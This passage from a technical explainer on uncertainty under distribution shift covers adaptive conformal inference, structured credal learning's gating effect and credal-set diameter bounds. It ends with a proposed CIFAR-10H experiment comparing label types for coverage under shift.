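| The approval rule | Suddenly, after 2,000 examples | The forest never fully learned the new rule, and uncertainty rose substantially |
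| The approval rule, to a simple threshold | Suddenly, after 1,500 examples | The forest learned the new rule, and epistemic uncertainty fell to zero |

The first two scenarios are covariate shifts. In the last two, the applicants stay the same and only the rule changes. The correct weights there would all be 1, so weighting would not change the conformal predictions. An uncertainty score could not change in response to the new rule until the forest had received labels produced by it. The example tracks accuracy and uncertainty but not coverage. A classifier that receives no labels after deployment could not recover in this way.

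Coverage can also recover if the true labels arrive promptly. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts its working error rate after every prediction. With a target of 90% and a step size of 0.01, the rate falls by 0.009 after each miss and rises by 0.001 after each success. These changes balance only if one prediction in ten is a miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% however the data change. But coverage can average 90% even if a long run of misses directly after a shift is followed by a period of needlessly large sets.

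### When inputs shift and annotators disagree

The repairs above treat labels as given. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) consider uncertainty about inputs and labels together. They start from a list of *environments* (possible input distributions) and a list of *labellers* (possible rules for assigning class probabilities to an input). Each pairing defines one possible population, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these.

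In the photograph example, 10% of photographs are blurred in the first environment and 50% in the second. Suppose two annotators agree on the sharp photographs. On blurred ones, the first annotator says "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, while the second reverses these proportions, so the total variation distance between them is 0.4. Averaged over all photographs, their disagreement is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 in the second. A team that measures disagreement only in the first environment would therefore underestimate disagreement in the second by a factor of five.

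Venkatesh and colleagues call this a *gating effect*, because the environment determines how much of the disagreement is visible. In a simulation, they moved the input distribution in equal steps past a region where two labellers disagreed. The distance between successive input distributions stayed at about 0.38, but the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels rose sharply in that region.

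They use the *diameter* of the credal set, the largest total variation distance between two of its members, as the penalty for learning in one population and predicting in another. Let η be the largest distance between two environments, here 0.4. The diameter is at least the larger of η and the greatest average disagreement, here 0.20. It is at most η plus the smaller of two numbers:

- the greatest average disagreement, 0.20
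- 1 − η times the greatest disagreement on any single input, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The diameter therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a direct calculation gives 0.4. The upper bound is too loose to predict performance, since it can add as much as 0.6 to an error rate. Its separate terms are more useful because they can be compared. Here the inputs contribute more than the labels, so adapting the classifier to blurred photographs should come before collecting more annotations. The approach also requires listing the environments and labellers in advance.

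### The missing experiment on imprecise labels

There is very little direct evidence on whether training on imprecise labels preserves accuracy, calibration or coverage under shift. The training experiments described earlier used test data similar to the training data. Methods such as CreDRO, which is designed to handle shifts by concentrating on difficult examples, are trained on precise labels.

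Wang and Chau did not test their two-headed classifier, POCC, on detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that detection concerns changes in the inputs, whereas the uncertainty they study comes from imprecise annotations. This is a fair reason to omit a detection test, but it does not show whether the classifier stays accurate and calibrated under a shift. The gating effect suggests that the two sources of uncertainty interact, since a new environment may contain many more of the inputs on which annotators disagree.

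Credal labels can reduce overconfidence, which makes a network give the true class a very low probability when it is wrong. But they don't discourage a network from relying on the camera or the background, and under the optimistic loss the network may even use such a feature to settle an ambiguous label.

Work on regression gives indirect reason to hope that coverage can hold up under shift. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) first builds a credal interval that widens where training examples are sparse, then uses conformal calibration to add the same margin everywhere. On standard benchmarks, the method kept its target coverage and adapted better to sparse data. If a shift moves inputs into sparse regions, those inputs get wider intervals. But the coverage guarantee still requires exchangeability, and the widening comes from the model's predictions and the density of the inputs,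 not from imprecise labels.

A direct test could use the annotators' votes in CIFAR-10H. Researchers would train the same network with the same schedule on four kinds of label: the majority class, the vote shares, a partial label containing every class with a substantial share of the votes, and a credal label wide enough to allow for sampling error. They would repeat the training with many random seeds and set each network's conformal threshold to give about 90% coverage on clean images. Differences in coverage on shifted images would then show how the kind of label affects coverage under shift.

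The test images should include corrupted versions, new photographs of the same classes, and mixtures with a larger share of images on which annotators disagree. Many people should also label the shifted images, because blur can change the label distribution. If 90% of people recognize a cat in the clean photograph but only 60% do in the blurred one, the clean photograph's vote shares are no longer the right standard for judging the probabilities or credal sets predicted for the blurred one.

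The experiment would mainly measure accuracy, ECE, coverage and set size before and after the shift. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a coverage rate near 90% is 0.3 percentage points, so the experiment could detect fairly small differences if the results also held across seeds. It could also use the same shifted images to compare POCC with a two-headed network trained on precise labels.
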